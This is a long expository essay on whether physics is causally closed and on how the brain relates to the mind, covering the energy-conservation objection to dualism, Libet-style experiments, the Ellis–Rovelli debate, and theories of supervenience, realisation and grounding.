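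Carroll argues that the Core Theory applies to the brain, even though colliders test a few particles at a time and a brain contains about 10²⁷. In the theory, a field responds only to other fields at the same point, so an electron obeys the same equation in a brain as in a rock. The particles in a brain are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If one divides the brain into cubes whose sides are the electron's Compton wavelength (2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, a natural unit of length for an electron), there is less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes. Carroll concedes that existing data do not strictly rule out laws that take effect only in very complex systems, as believers in strong emergence propose, but such laws would overturn the principle that fields interact only locally.

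The argument is very strong against any mental influence that is itself a quantum field. It does not rule out a soul that acts on matter without being a field, but such a soul would make the Core Theory false inside people's heads. According to the Santa Fe Institute's account of his work in *The quantum field theory on which the everyday world supervenes* (2022), Carroll accepts that he has no airtight proof. He says that sceptics must specify exactly how the theory's equation should change. That is a reasonable demand of a rival theory. Interactionists have not met it, which makes their view less credible but does not refute it.

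### The conservation objection

Many philosophers have preferred a quicker argument, based on the conservation of energy. Daniel Dennett, for example, argued that changing a particle's path takes energy and that a non-physical mind has none. If such a mind moved something in the brain, energy would appear from nowhere, which would violate the conservation law.

The difficulty is that energy is conserved only if the laws of nature do not change over time. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws follow from symmetries, which are ways in which the laws of nature stay the same. Energy conservation follows if the laws do not change over time, and momentum conservation follows if they do not change from place to place. She also proved the converse, that conservation implies the symmetry, so conservation fails when an outside influence that comes and goes breaks the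 symmetry.

Pitts illustrates this with a body moving vertically under gravity. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + mgz,

where m is its mass, v its speed, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. As long as g is constant, E is too. If something outside the system makes g vary, E changes at the rate mz(dg/dt).

For example, suppose a one-kilogram ball falls from a height of five metres, with g equal to 10 metres per second squared. In one case nothing interferes, and in the other an outside influence suddenly raises g to 12 when the ball is three metres from the ground. The table gives the ball's kinetic plus potential energy, in joules.

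| Height of the ball | No outside influence | Outside influence at three metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 |
| 3 metres | 20 + 30 = 50 | 20 + 36 = 56 |
| Just above the ground | 50 + 0 = 50 | 56 + 0 = 56 |

In the second case the ball ends up with six extra joules. A physicist who measured them would infer that something outside had acted on the ball, not that the measurement was impossible. She would then look for the source, perhaps a passing mass, and expect the total energy to be conserved once she included it. If the source were a non-physical mind, there would be no further physical system to include. But the law would have failed only because its condition, that nothing acts on the system from outside, was not met, and interactionists say that this is exactly what happens in a brain.

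Pitts therefore thinks that the objection begs the question, because anyone who assumes that energy is conserved in the brain has already assumed that no soul acts there. Observations of steam engines and refrigerators do not support that assumption, since nobody thought that souls acted on those machines. He also rejects the philosopher Mario Bunge's fear that physics and chemistry would collapse if minds moved matter. Conservation laws apply separately at each place, so a small failure of conservation in a brain would not affect how refrigerators work.

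The same mathematics counts against interactionists who want to keep the conservation laws. C. D. Broad suggested that the mind might redirect energy within the brain without adding any. Pitts answers that a mind that acts only on one brain breaks the symmetry between places, so momentum is not conserved even if the total energy is. Leibniz made the same reply to the Cartesians. An equal and opposite change somewhere else would not restore conservation, because it would be a second violation.

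Pitts also doubts that mental forces could obey the conservation laws, as the ones Papineau considers do. The two seem to have different cases in mind. If a force depended only on how the particles in a brain were arranged, as the gravity between two bodies depends on their distance, its law would be the same at all times and energy would be conserved. A mind that intervenes from outside, by decisions that no such law describes, could not meet this condition.

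Barbara Montero argued in 2006 that the conservation objection works only on the assumptions that causation always involves a transfer of energy and that anything with energy is physical. Together with the claim that mind and body interact, these assumptions already imply that the mind is physical, so the conservation of energy adds nothing to the argument.

Koksvik, in *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism*, replies that the objection does not need a theory of causation as energy transfer. He imagines an all-powerful non-physical being that simply makes a particle in someone's brain be somewhere else. However the being does this, the brain's energy will very probably be different afterwards. He restates the objection with a "closed" system defined as one that no energy enters or leaves:

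1. Energy is conserved in any closed system.
2. The physical world is a closed system.
3. If a non-physical mind changes a physical system, it changes the system's energy.
4. If it does that, energy is not conserved in the physical world.
5. Therefore, no non-physical mind changes a physical system.

This version of the argument depends on conservation, so Koksvik seems right that conservation is relevant. He does not claim to have refuted interactionism, because someone could reject the third premise and say that minds make only those changes that leave the brain's energy the same. Such changes are a small minority of the possible ones, so this reply would greatly restrict what a mind could do. Pitts's complaint also applies to the first premise. Koksvik himself says that the evidence for conservation comes from entirely physical systems and that nobody has tested the law in every circumstance.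 If interactionism is true, the untested circumstances include those in a living brain.

Lowe adds that physicists do not treat these laws as beyond question. In Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold's steady-state model of the universe, new matter, and therefore new energy, appears continually. The model was a serious scientific proposal, to be assessed by astronomical observation.

A newer version of the conservation objection does not so obviously assume its conclusion. Some dualists have welcomed general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because many physicists think that energy conservation fails in it anyway. Pitts argues that the theory makes things harder for dualists. Its equations restrict outside influences in a way that earlier theories did not, and they rule out the simplest kinds of mental influence, those that a few numbers at each point could describe. More complicated influences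 are still possible, so this argument does not refute dualism either.

### Does physics entail closure?

Papineau argues for closure from conservation together with evidence that there is no special mental energy, not from conservation alone. Gibb argues that even this combination needs two more premises. The first is that nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some, which Broad would deny. The second, which Gibb herself denies, is that something non-physical could help determine a physical effect only by changing the amount or distribution of energy or momentum. In her view, a mental event can make a movement possible without any such change, by preventing something that would otherwise have prevented the movement.

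Tiehen uses a similar idea to argue that no set of physical facts could entail closure. He imagines a game of billiards in a world with the same physical facts and laws as ours. A non-physical substance, ectoplasm, is about to stop the eight-ball on its way to the pocket, but a second non-physical substance stops the ectoplasm first. The ball rolls in, and no energy appears or disappears. Without the second substance the ball would have stopped, so that substance seems to be a cause of the ball's going in. Closure is therefore false in that world, even though it is physically identical to ours.

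One could object that a cause must produce its effect through a physical process, so removing an obstacle is not enough. Tiehen replies that, on that view, many ordinary causal claims would also be false, including claims about the mind. His case seems to show that closure is not a logical consequence of physics. But it gives no reason to think that closure is false, because nobody has evidence of hidden substances that cancel each other out.

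*Causal closure of the physical, mental causation, and physics* (Dimitrijević 2019) argues that the usual evidence counts only against mental forces that accelerate things, as Newton's forces do. A mind might instead alter the probabilities of different states in a living system, redistributing energy and momentum and making neurons act together more often than physics predicts. But an agent that could sort energy without doing work would resemble Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that separates fast molecules from slow ones and so breaks the second law of thermodynamics. The proposal also conflicts with closure, which covers the probabilities of chance events too. The paper does not show that minds act in this way, but it identifies an effect to look for.

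The standard reply to all these doubts is that the case for closure is inductive. *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure* describes the usual defence as an appeal to many confirming cases and the absence of disconfirming ones. On Andrew Melnyk's account, which Tiehen quotes, scientists first find, without having to assume physicalism, that the best explanations of many particular physical effects cite only physical causes. They then generalise to all physical effects. This generalisation could be wrong, as could any other in science.

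Tiehen doubts that fundamental physics can supply the confirming cases. Its basic equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, whereas causes normally come before their effects. They also relate the state of a whole region to a later state, without identifying one local event, such as striking a match, as the cause. If there is no causation in fundamental physics, its successes are not examples of physical causes producing physical effects.

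A defender of closure can answer by dropping the word "cause". Carroll claims that a system's complete physical state and the equations of the Core Theory determine how the system will develop, apart from chances that the theory also specifies. That claim leaves a mind outside physics as little room to affect behaviour as a claim about causes would. There are also many ordinary causes in physiology, such as the chemical signal that makes a muscle contract. Pitts raises a harder problem for the induction by asking whether cases from outside the brain are a fair sample of what happens inside it.

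### What would count against closure

Closure is an empirical claim, so observations could count against it. The clearest example would be a particle, or an ion channel in a neuron's membrane, moving when the physical forces on it were too weak to move it. Measuring the brain's total energy would be a poor way to find such a case. Pitts notes that energy is hard to measure directly in fundamental physics, and that a better test is whether things move as the equations predict.

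If physical causes fix only probabilities, a single surprising event would prove little. Researchers would need to find that neurons fired more or less often than expected from their physical state, or in the kind of unexplained coordination that Dimitrijević describes. The departure would also have to persist after they had ruled out faulty equipment and unknown physical influences. Even a confirmed new force would refute closure only if it were fundamentally mental, and a force that also acted on rocks presumably would not be.

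An interactionist can say that the departures are too small for anyone to have noticed. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, whom Pitts quotes, accepts that this is possible but thinks interactionists must give some reason to expect it. The departures also cannot be arbitrarily small, because a mind that affects behaviour has to make at least some neurons fire when they otherwise would not. Pitts cites a 1999 paper in which Wilson calculated the smallest disturbance that would do this, for example by opening sodium channels or releasing a chemical messenger. Wilson found that the disturbance would be significantly too large to be hidden within quantum uncertainty.

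A gap in what physiologists can explain would be much weaker evidence. Nobody can use the Core Theory to calculate what a whole brain will do, just as meteorologists can't calculate the path of every raindrop. Failing to predict a person's next word does not show that something non-physical chose it.

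## Whether the state of the brain settles behaviour

Neuroscientists can study what moves the body more directly than physicists can, by recording from a living brain or passing electric current through it. They find a correlation when some brain activity regularly accompanies or precedes a movement. To show causation, they have to change the activity and see the movement change. Causal closure requires more than causation, because physical causes must be sufficient to fix the movement or its odds. Nobody can test that directly for a whole person, because it would mean putting someone into exactly the same physical state many times.

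### Electric current and movement

Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brain to find out what each area does. *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (Fried, Katz and colleagues, 1991) reports the effects of stimulating 299 sites on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres in 13 patients. Many of the sites were in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. The current had an effect at 129 sites. At 81 of these the patient moved, sometimes bending a single joint or moving several parts of the body together. At 15 sites, in four patients, the current produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen.

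The experimenters decided when to switch the current on, so this is good evidence that brain activity causes both movements and urges. But the urges and movements did not match closely. When the team raised the current at a site that had produced an urge, the patient sometimes made a different movement from the one they had felt an urge to make, and at some sites nothing moved. Urges are also hard to evoke. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 452 stimulations of the same part of the brain in 38 patients. Movements followed 141 stimulations, and an urge without a movement followed only two.

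Electrical stimulation of the brain can also make people wrong about whether they have moved. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave them a strong desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. With a stronger current, they were convinced that they had moved, although electrodes detected no activity in their muscles. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made their mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved. People can therefore move without being aware of it, but it does not follow that awareness does nothing when it is present.

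Even where the current reliably moved an arm, it needed a working spinal cord, muscles and the rest of the brain to do so. Its effects on speech were crude. The patients in the 1991 experiments held a vowel, slowed down or fell silent, but the current never made anyone say anything like "that hurts". An interactionist can also accept all these results, because showing that stimulating the brain can move the body does not show that the brain normally works without a nonphysical mind acting on it.

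### Libet's clock and the readiness potential

In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the best-known experiment on the timing of voluntary action. Participants watched a clock, moved whenever they felt like it, then reported the clock time at which they first became aware of deciding to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the "readiness potential", a slow build-up of voltage that can start a second or more before a voluntary movement. According to *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action*, the build-up began more than 350 milliseconds before the participants were aware of their decision. Many scientists concluded that the brain starts a voluntary action unconsciously and that the feeling of deciding comes afterwards.

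Libet recorded brain activity without altering it, so his result is a correlation, and the readiness potential may not even correlate with the start of a decision. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer repeated the experiment and compared trials in which people became aware of their decision early with trials in which they became aware of it late. If the readiness potential caused the awareness, it should have started earlier on the early trials. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that it tended to start later. A different signal, which appears when the brain prepares to move one particular hand, did start earlier when awareness came earlier.

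Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argued that much of the build-up comes from the way researchers average their recordings. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system has a level x, which changes over each short time Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise.

Here I is a weak, steady push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, and kx is a leak that pulls x down more strongly the higher it is. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Because the push is weak, x levels off below the threshold, and only a chance run of upward noise carries it over. Researchers who average the seconds of brain activity before many movements will see a smooth rise, because they have picked out the occasions when the noise happened to climb. They will see it even though the brain had not decided to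 move when the rise began.

The team chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the early part of the average readiness potential of 14 people (r² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The team then tested a new prediction by interrupting participants with clicks at random moments, each a signal to press a button at once. If activity constantly drifts up and down, the fastest presses should come when it is already close to the threshold. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was further in the direction of the readiness potential for the fastest third of presses than for the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for the clicks, because the timing was unpredictable.

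On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is roughly when people report the urge. That removes much of the reason to think the brain has decided long before the person knows. It does not create a role for a non-physical mind, because the fluctuations are also brain activity.

### Predicting movements from neurons

Recordings from inside the brain are more detailed than recordings from the scalp. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, had 12 epilepsy patients perform Libet's task. They recorded 760 units, meaning single neurons or small clusters, in the medial frontal lobe, which includes the supplementary motor area. In the last 400 milliseconds before the reported time of the decision, 128 of these units (17 per cent) changed their firing rate from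 baseline, compared with 8 per cent of units in the temporal lobe. From the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, the team could predict a decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before its reported time.

This is much better than guessing, but it is still a correlation, well short of showing that the recorded activity was sufficient for the decision. The predictions were sometimes wrong. The team also aligned the recordings to decisions that the patients did make, which leaves open how often similar activity rises and fades without a decision. The errors don't show that the state of the whole brain is insufficient either, since a few hundred neurons are a tiny sample, and activity in the rest of the brain might have determined the decision.

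The times that people report may also be unreliable. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) worked with a man whose arms and legs were paralysed. A computer read his intention to close his hand from 96 electrodes in his motor cortex, then stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. On average, the neurons began to respond 14 milliseconds after the time he reported forming the intention, although the team thought this timing was reliable only to within about 120 milliseconds.

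In some trials, the researchers switched off the muscle stimulation, so his hand stayed still when he intended to close it. He judged that his intention occurred about 200 milliseconds earlier in these trials than in those where the hand moved. Whether the hand moved after the intention had therefore affected when he thought the intention occurred. This shift is more than half of Libet's gap. He was only one participant, and he also misjudged the timing of his movements by about half a second, so the size of the effect may differ in other people.

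The same experiment is unusually good evidence of causation, because the researchers could see each link between the motor cortex and the hand. The activity at those 96 electrodes was enough to close the hand, but only with the computer and the stimulator.

In animals, scientists can record from more of the brain at once. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used activity from across the cortex to predict mice's actions several seconds in advance. This too is correlation, since a signal can predict an action without causing it. A complete map of an animal's wiring would not be enough to determine what the animal does, because the same wiring can produce different behaviour depending on which neurons are active, how strong their connections are and what the animal is sensing.

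### Why the brain alone is not enough

The brain's effect on the body depends on the spinal cord, nerves and muscles. A paralysed man's brain could be in a state that would make most people's hands close, and his hand would not move. The body also affects the brain through hormones and blood sugar, and gut bacteria affect it through the immune system and the vagus nerve.

What a brain does also depends on its surroundings. In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), George Ellis, a mathematician and cosmologist at the University of Cape Town, gives the example of someone who sees a car crash. The crash changes every later state of that person's brain, but nothing in the brain beforehand determined that the crash would happen. Ellis concludes that the state of a brain at one time cannot determine what that brain will do later.

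That conclusion is correct, and it is consistent with causal closure. The physical cause of what someone does can include anything whose influence could reach them before they do it. Since no influence travels faster than light, what a person says one second from now can depend, at most, on what is happening now within about 300,000 kilometres. Nearly all of that region makes no practical difference. For the person at the stove, the relevant physical system includes the brain, the rest of the body, the hot metal and whoever else is in the kitchen.

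### Random events in neurons

A neuron sends signals by letting charged atoms through ion channels, tiny pores in its membrane. Heat constantly jostles the channels, so they open and close at irregular moments. Ellis cites an estimate that a fast-moving water molecule hits each of a cell's molecular machines about every tenth of a trillionth of a second. A signal that arrives at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, may or may not release the chemical that carries it onward. These effects reach whole neurons. Fried and colleagues found that the gaps between firings were about as irregular as those of a purely random process.

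"Random" can mean that nobody could predict an event in practice, as with the roll of a die, or that nothing beforehand fixed it. Irregular firing is evidence of the first kind of randomness but not necessarily the second, because the collisions that cause it might be determined. If quantum chance affects some of those collisions, the brain is not deterministic. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025) points out that even this is uncertain, because some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic.

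Either way, noise does not introduce a non-physical cause. As with the burnt person who might complain or swear, a mind could affect the outcome only by changing the odds. If the physical state of a synapse gives each arriving signal a 30 per cent chance of getting through, about 300 out of 1,000 will do so, give or take about 15. A mind that helped signals through would raise that number. If it kept the total at 300 but chose which signals got through, the successes would line up with the person's purposes, which would not happen if each signal's chance were independent.

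Noise might still greatly affect what people do. In Schurger's model, it largely determines when they move. Ellis mentions a proposal that creativity depends on random neural firing, which can move the brain from one stable pattern of activity to another. He also argues that living things use randomness by generating many possibilities and keeping those that meet their needs, as the immune system does. He thinks this lets an organism's purposes select what its molecules do. But whatever does the selecting, such as a receptor that binds one molecule and not another, is also physical.

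### Ellis and Rovelli

Ellis argued in another 2020 paper, *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, that particle physics is not causally complete by itself in living things, because higher levels of organisation constrain what the particles do. The theoretical physicist Carlo Rovelli objected, and Ellis published an edited version of their correspondence.

Rovelli holds that the detailed physical state at the start of any process fixes the probabilities of everything that follows, whether or not anyone can calculate them. He compares the brain to the tide at Marseille. Nobody could work out how high a drop of water will rise by adding up the pull of every grain of matter in the solar system, so astronomers talk about planets, and they can correctly say that Jupiter made the drop rise slightly higher. But Jupiter is made of some of those grains, so its pull is already included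 in theirs. Rovelli thinks that a person's excitement affects the electrons in their body in the same way.

Ellis agrees that the laws of physics never change, and he thinks Rovelli is right about periods too short for the brain's structure to change. During these periods, electrons and ions flow through a fixed set of connections. Over longer periods people learn, which strengthens some connections and weakens others, so the same laws operate under different constraints. Someone who hears that a pandemic has begun will think and act differently afterwards. "Pandemic" is not a concept in particle physics, yet the news changes where currents flow in the brain. Ellis concludes that physics makes these outcomes possible but does not determine them.

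Rovelli replies with an example of two planets where people play chess. The planets look the same, except that players on one may castle after moving the king and players on the other may not, which leads to different games. Rovelli says the planets could not be physically identical, because players who follow different rules have different memories, and so different synapses. The rules are part of the planets' physical state and do not act on it from outside.

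Ellis seems to concede most of what Rovelli's argument requires. Ellis accepts that the microscopic state fixes the higher-level state at the same moment, and that over a short enough step physics alone fixes what happens next. Learning consists of many such steps, some of which alter synapses. If the physical state fixes each step, or the odds of each step, it also fixes the whole series, or its odds, provided the system includes everything that reaches the brain along the way.

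Ellis calls enlarging the system this way the "whole universe gambit" and argues that it fails for several reasons. One is quantum chance. A cosmic ray might damage a gene and eventually affect someone's thoughts, and no earlier state fixes exactly when the ray will strike. This is a good objection to determinism, but Rovelli claims only that physics fixes the probabilities. Ellis answers that statistics are not enough, because something has to explain the particular words in Rovelli's emails. But suppose physical chance left open which of two sentences Rovelli would write. His reasons for preferring one could affect which one he wrote only by changing the odds or by already being part of the physical state that set them. Ellis rules out changing the odds when he says that the laws of physics hold without exception.

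Ellis also appeals to chaos. Tiny differences in the air can grow into a storm, which affects whether people take an umbrella, and nobody can measure the air precisely enough to predict this. But in the equations of chaos, identical starting states have the same future, so unpredictability does not show that the outcome was undetermined. Ellis would have a stronger case if physical quantities had no infinitely precise values, because there would then be no exact starting state. That would be another source of physical chance.

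Ellis also argues that incoming information cannot determine a unique state of the brain, because many arrangements of molecules could store the same belief. This is true of the information alone. But the brain of a person who hears the news is already in one particular arrangement, and Rovelli claims that this arrangement and the incoming sound waves together determine the next one.

The table separates the points on which they agree from the one on which they do not.

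| Claim | Ellis | Rovelli |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics hold unchanged in the brain | Yes | Yes |
| People need ideas such as learning and chess to understand behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| A brain's present state alone fixes what it does later | No | No |
| Physics fixes every particular event and not just its probability | No | He claims only the probability |
| Higher-level causes add something that the complete physical state leaves out | Yes | No |

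Much of Ellis's case for the last claim concerns explanation. *Quantum physics and biology* (2023), which takes the same side, notes that the laws of electromagnetism alone do not determine any specific outcome, and that a full account of the antifreeze protein in Arctic cod has to mention the freezing water they live in. Both points are right, and a list of particle positions would explain very poorly why cod have the protein. But Rovelli is talking about the laws together with a starting state, and earlier physical states included the water, the fish and their ancestors.

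The word "cause" adds to the confusion. Rovelli is sympathetic to Bertrand Russell's view that fundamental physics contains no causes. Tiehen raises the same worry about the evidence for closure. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* sets out one version of this view, on which we can identify an intention as the cause of an action only if we ignore most of the microscopic detail. Rovelli and Ellis can therefore both say that smoking causes cancer, or that an intention made someone move, and still disagree about what the physical state determines.

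They do conflict if Ellis means that higher levels make particles behave in ways that their complete state and the laws of physics do not entail, which is called strong emergence. Predictions from physics should then fail in some cases, at least in principle, but his examples of learning, weather and disease are not such cases. The evidence so far favours Rovelli on determination, although Ellis is right that studying a brain on its own, or describing it only in terms of particles, would leave most behaviour unexplained.

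Rovelli's example of the chess planets does not settle whether two physically identical players must feel the same when they lose. The rules of chess must make a physical difference in the players' synapses because they change which moves people make. That reasoning would not apply to a feeling that had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

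## The difference between determining the mind and realising it

Neuroscientists and philosophers often say that the brain determines the mind. This implies that a person's experience cannot change unless something physical changes too, but it leaves open whether the experience itself is physical. Almost everyone in the debate, including most dualists, can therefore accept the claim.

### Two strengths of supervenience

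The technical name for this relation is supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco landscape molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so the colours on a canvas supervene on its molecules. A painting's price does not, since the copy would sell for much less than the original.

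The word "cannot" in this definition can express a weaker or a stronger kind of necessity. Given a physical law called the Wiedemann–Franz law, two metals at the same temperature cannot differ in how well they conduct electricity without also differing in how well they conduct heat, but they might have under different laws. Two perfect spheres with the same volume, however, must have the same surface area whatever the laws of nature are. Philosophers call the weaker kind of necessity "nomological" and the stronger kind "metaphysical".

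In the case of pain, the weaker claim is that as long as our laws of nature hold, anyone in exactly the same physical state as a burnt person is also in pain. The stronger claim is that this would be true under any laws. Dualists can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, Chalmers (2002) argues in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that zombies probably cannot exist in our world but could have existed in a universe with different laws. He borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God creates all the physical processes in the world and then has to do more work to ensure that the world contains consciousness.

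Physicalists think that nothing had to be added to the physical facts for minds to exist, so they need the stronger claim. Many allow that there could have been a world physically just like ours but with a ghost added, so they claim only that a world with all our physical facts and nothing extra would contain all our minds. They also tend to compare whole worlds instead of single brains, because what a belief is about may depend on the believer's surroundings.

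### A law from brain to pain

Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, writes out the sort of law that a dualist like Chalmers needs:

It is a fundamental law that, for any x, if x has C-fibre firing, then x has pain.

If a fundamental law, meaning one that no deeper law explains, linked C-fibre firing to pain, neuroscientists would find a perfect correlation between the two. They could correctly say that the brain determines whether someone is in pain. Pain would still be something in addition to the physical facts, and a universe with the same physics but without this law would lack it.

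Interactionists can accept such a law as easily as epiphenomenalists can. Wilson (2024) notes in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* that theories of emergence typically agree that, given the laws of nature, the same physical base always comes with the same emergent feature. This includes theories that give the feature new powers to affect matter.

Schaffer thinks laws of this kind are implausible. Fundamental laws in physics concern simple properties, and C-fibre firing is a property of a large and complicated system. Restating the law in terms of particles would not help, because countless arrangements of particles count as C-fibre firing, and the law would have to list them all. Dualists could link experience to something simpler, such as information or individual particles, but Schaffer argues that these options all require further speculation. These problems count against dualism, but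 they do not make the law incoherent, and the brain would determine the mind in a world where the law held.

The stronger kind of supervenience is not quite physicalism either, because it is only a pattern of variation and may hold for irrelevant reasons. For example, the property of being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo trivially supervenes on being dusty, because nothing can have that property and so no two things can differ in it. Someone could also hold that pain is a wholly non-physical property that accompanies C-fibre firing in every possible world. Melnyk, in *Realization and the Formulation of Physicalism*, objects that physicalists need more than a necessary connection. The physical facts must make up the pain and make it true that someone is in pain. Physicalists have proposed several relations that might meet this requirement, and each is easier to understand when applied to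 the temperature of a gas.

### Identity and the octopus

The closest relation is identity. All water is H₂O and all H₂O is water, and nobody needs a law to explain why the two always occur together. The temperature of a gas is a similar case. In a simple gas such as helium,

average kinetic energy of an atom = (3/2)kT,

where T is the temperature measured from absolute zero and k is a constant. According to the usual account, temperature in a gas is this average energy of motion, expressed in different units. If pain is C-fibre stimulation in the same sense, a zombie with active C-fibres is impossible, because it would have to be in a state and not be in it.

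Hilary Putnam raised an objection in 1967 that persuaded many physicalists to give up the identity theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, he pointed out that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If pain is one particular physical and chemical state, that state must occur in all of them whenever they are in pain, and their nervous systems seem too different for that. It must also occur in any other creature that could feel pain, including imaginary Martians with green slime in place of neurons. His argument has two premises:

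1. Different kinds of physical state can realise the same kind of mental state.
2. If they can, that kind of mental state is not identical with any one of those physical kinds.
3. Therefore, some kinds of mental state are not identical with any one physical kind.

The argument does not rule out identity between individual mental and physical events. The series "1 1 2" contains three numerals but only two types of numeral, and similarly pain is one type of state with many instances. Jerry Fodor argued that each instance could be identical with some physical event even if the type had no single physical counterpart. But this weaker identity faces the problem of the soprano and the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* attributes a version of this problem to Ted Honderich.

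Lewis replied to Putnam that a mental state can be identical to a physical state within one kind of creature. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if they refer to different weeks, and pain could likewise be one state in humans and another in octopuses. Temperature seems to work this way. It is a different quantity in a solid, where molecules vibrate in place, than in a gas, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Yet temperature is a textbook example of explaining one thing entirely in terms of another. Ned Block objected that if psychologists divided mental states this finely, they would lose most of the generalisations that hold across different creatures.

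Another reply is that Putnam's supporters compare a broad mental state with overly narrow physical ones. Suppose three molecules have energies of 1, 2 and 6 units, and three others have 3 units each. Both arrangements have an average energy of 3 units, and that average is as physical as the individual energies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism*, by Papineau, suggests that a desire might similarly be identical with a generic brain state that many arrangements of neurons share.

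Some scientific evidence supports this reply. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complained that philosophers treat mental states as the same on the basis of loose similarities, while treating brain states as different because of small details. Neuroscientists study monkeys to learn about human vision, and this works because the brains are alike at the level of detail that matters. John Bickle found a more striking example in memory, where the same chain of chemical signals helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. By altering a single protein in this chain, experimenters produced animals that had normal short-term memory but could not form long-term memories.

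Defenders of multiple realisability also point to changes within one person. After an injury, another part of the brain may take over a lost function. Bickle and Kim answer that people usually perform the function much worse afterwards, so it is less clear that the function is the same. Lawrence Shapiro adds that not every physical difference matters. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so they are not different realisations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense.

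Whether any of this saves the identity theory of pain depends on what scientists find. Nobody has yet identified a physical property that all creatures in pain have and all others lack, and it would be hard to test a candidate in an octopus without already knowing when octopuses are in pain. Making the property broad enough to cover slime as well as neurons is also risky, because the only thing the different states share may be what they do.

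### Playing a role

Functionalists accept that conclusion. They think that pain is like a mousetrap, which can be made of anything that does the job. Melnyk turns this idea into an exact definition of realisation. A "functional" kind, in this sense, is one that something belongs to simply by being of some kind or other that meets a certain condition. The condition is usually a causal role, although Melnyk allows other sorts. A physical event then realises a mental event if:

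- the mental event belongs to a functional kind;
- the physical event belongs to a kind that meets the condition for that functional kind; and
- the mental event is the very one whose existence this guarantees.

If having a certain temperature is having some property or other that sends heat into colder objects and moves a thermometer to a certain mark, then the average energy of a gas's molecules realises its temperature, because it does both. No extra law is needed to produce the temperature. Melnyk's own example is a headache. If having a headache is being in some state or other that represents a disorder in one's head, and a brain event represents such a disorder, then nothing else needs to happen for the person to have a headache.

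Lewis also defined pain by its causal role, but he used the word "pain" for whatever state plays that role, which makes human pain identical to a brain state. If pain is instead the property of having some state that plays that role, humans and octopuses can share it despite their different nervous systems.

The three conditions allow a soul to realise a pain, if souls exist and can play the role. Melnyk therefore adds that in physical realisation the realiser is physical and meets the condition solely because of the physical facts and the laws of physics. A brain state that made people complain only with a soul's help would not qualify. This also explains why the mind supervenes on the physical. Any world with the same physical facts and physical laws contains something that plays the role of pain, and on this view playing the role is all that pain requires. Dualists will object that a state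 could play the role without hurting.

### Grounding and shared powers

Some philosophers prefer to use grounding, a relation that does not require them to define pain by what it does. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. Stenwall (2020), in *A grounding physicalist solution to the causal exclusion problem*, gives the example of a rectangle. Having four sides and equal angles is enough to make a figure a rectangle. Unlike supervenience, grounding is supposed to be explanatory and to run in only one direction. A gas has its temperature in virtue of how its molecules move. On Stenwall's view, a man is in pain in virtue of physical facts such as the firing of his C-fibres, although the fact that he is in pain is distinct from those physical facts.

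Constitution is a similar idea that applies to objects. A lump of clay constitutes a statue, but many philosophers deny that the two are identical, because squashing the clay would destroy the statue but not the lump.

The rectangle is a very favourable case for grounding because anyone who knows what a rectangle is can see why four sides and equal angles are enough. Nobody can see why C-fibre firing is enough for pain. Without such an explanation, the claim that the brain grounds pain looks rather like the dualist's law, except that the connection is said to hold with a stronger kind of necessity. Stenwall discusses a related problem. If it is a basic fact that C-fibre firing grounds pain, then one of the basic facts about the world concerns pain, which physicalists want to avoid. If some further fact grounds it, the same question arises about that grounding, and so on. Stenwall mentions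 several possible answers but sets the problem aside.

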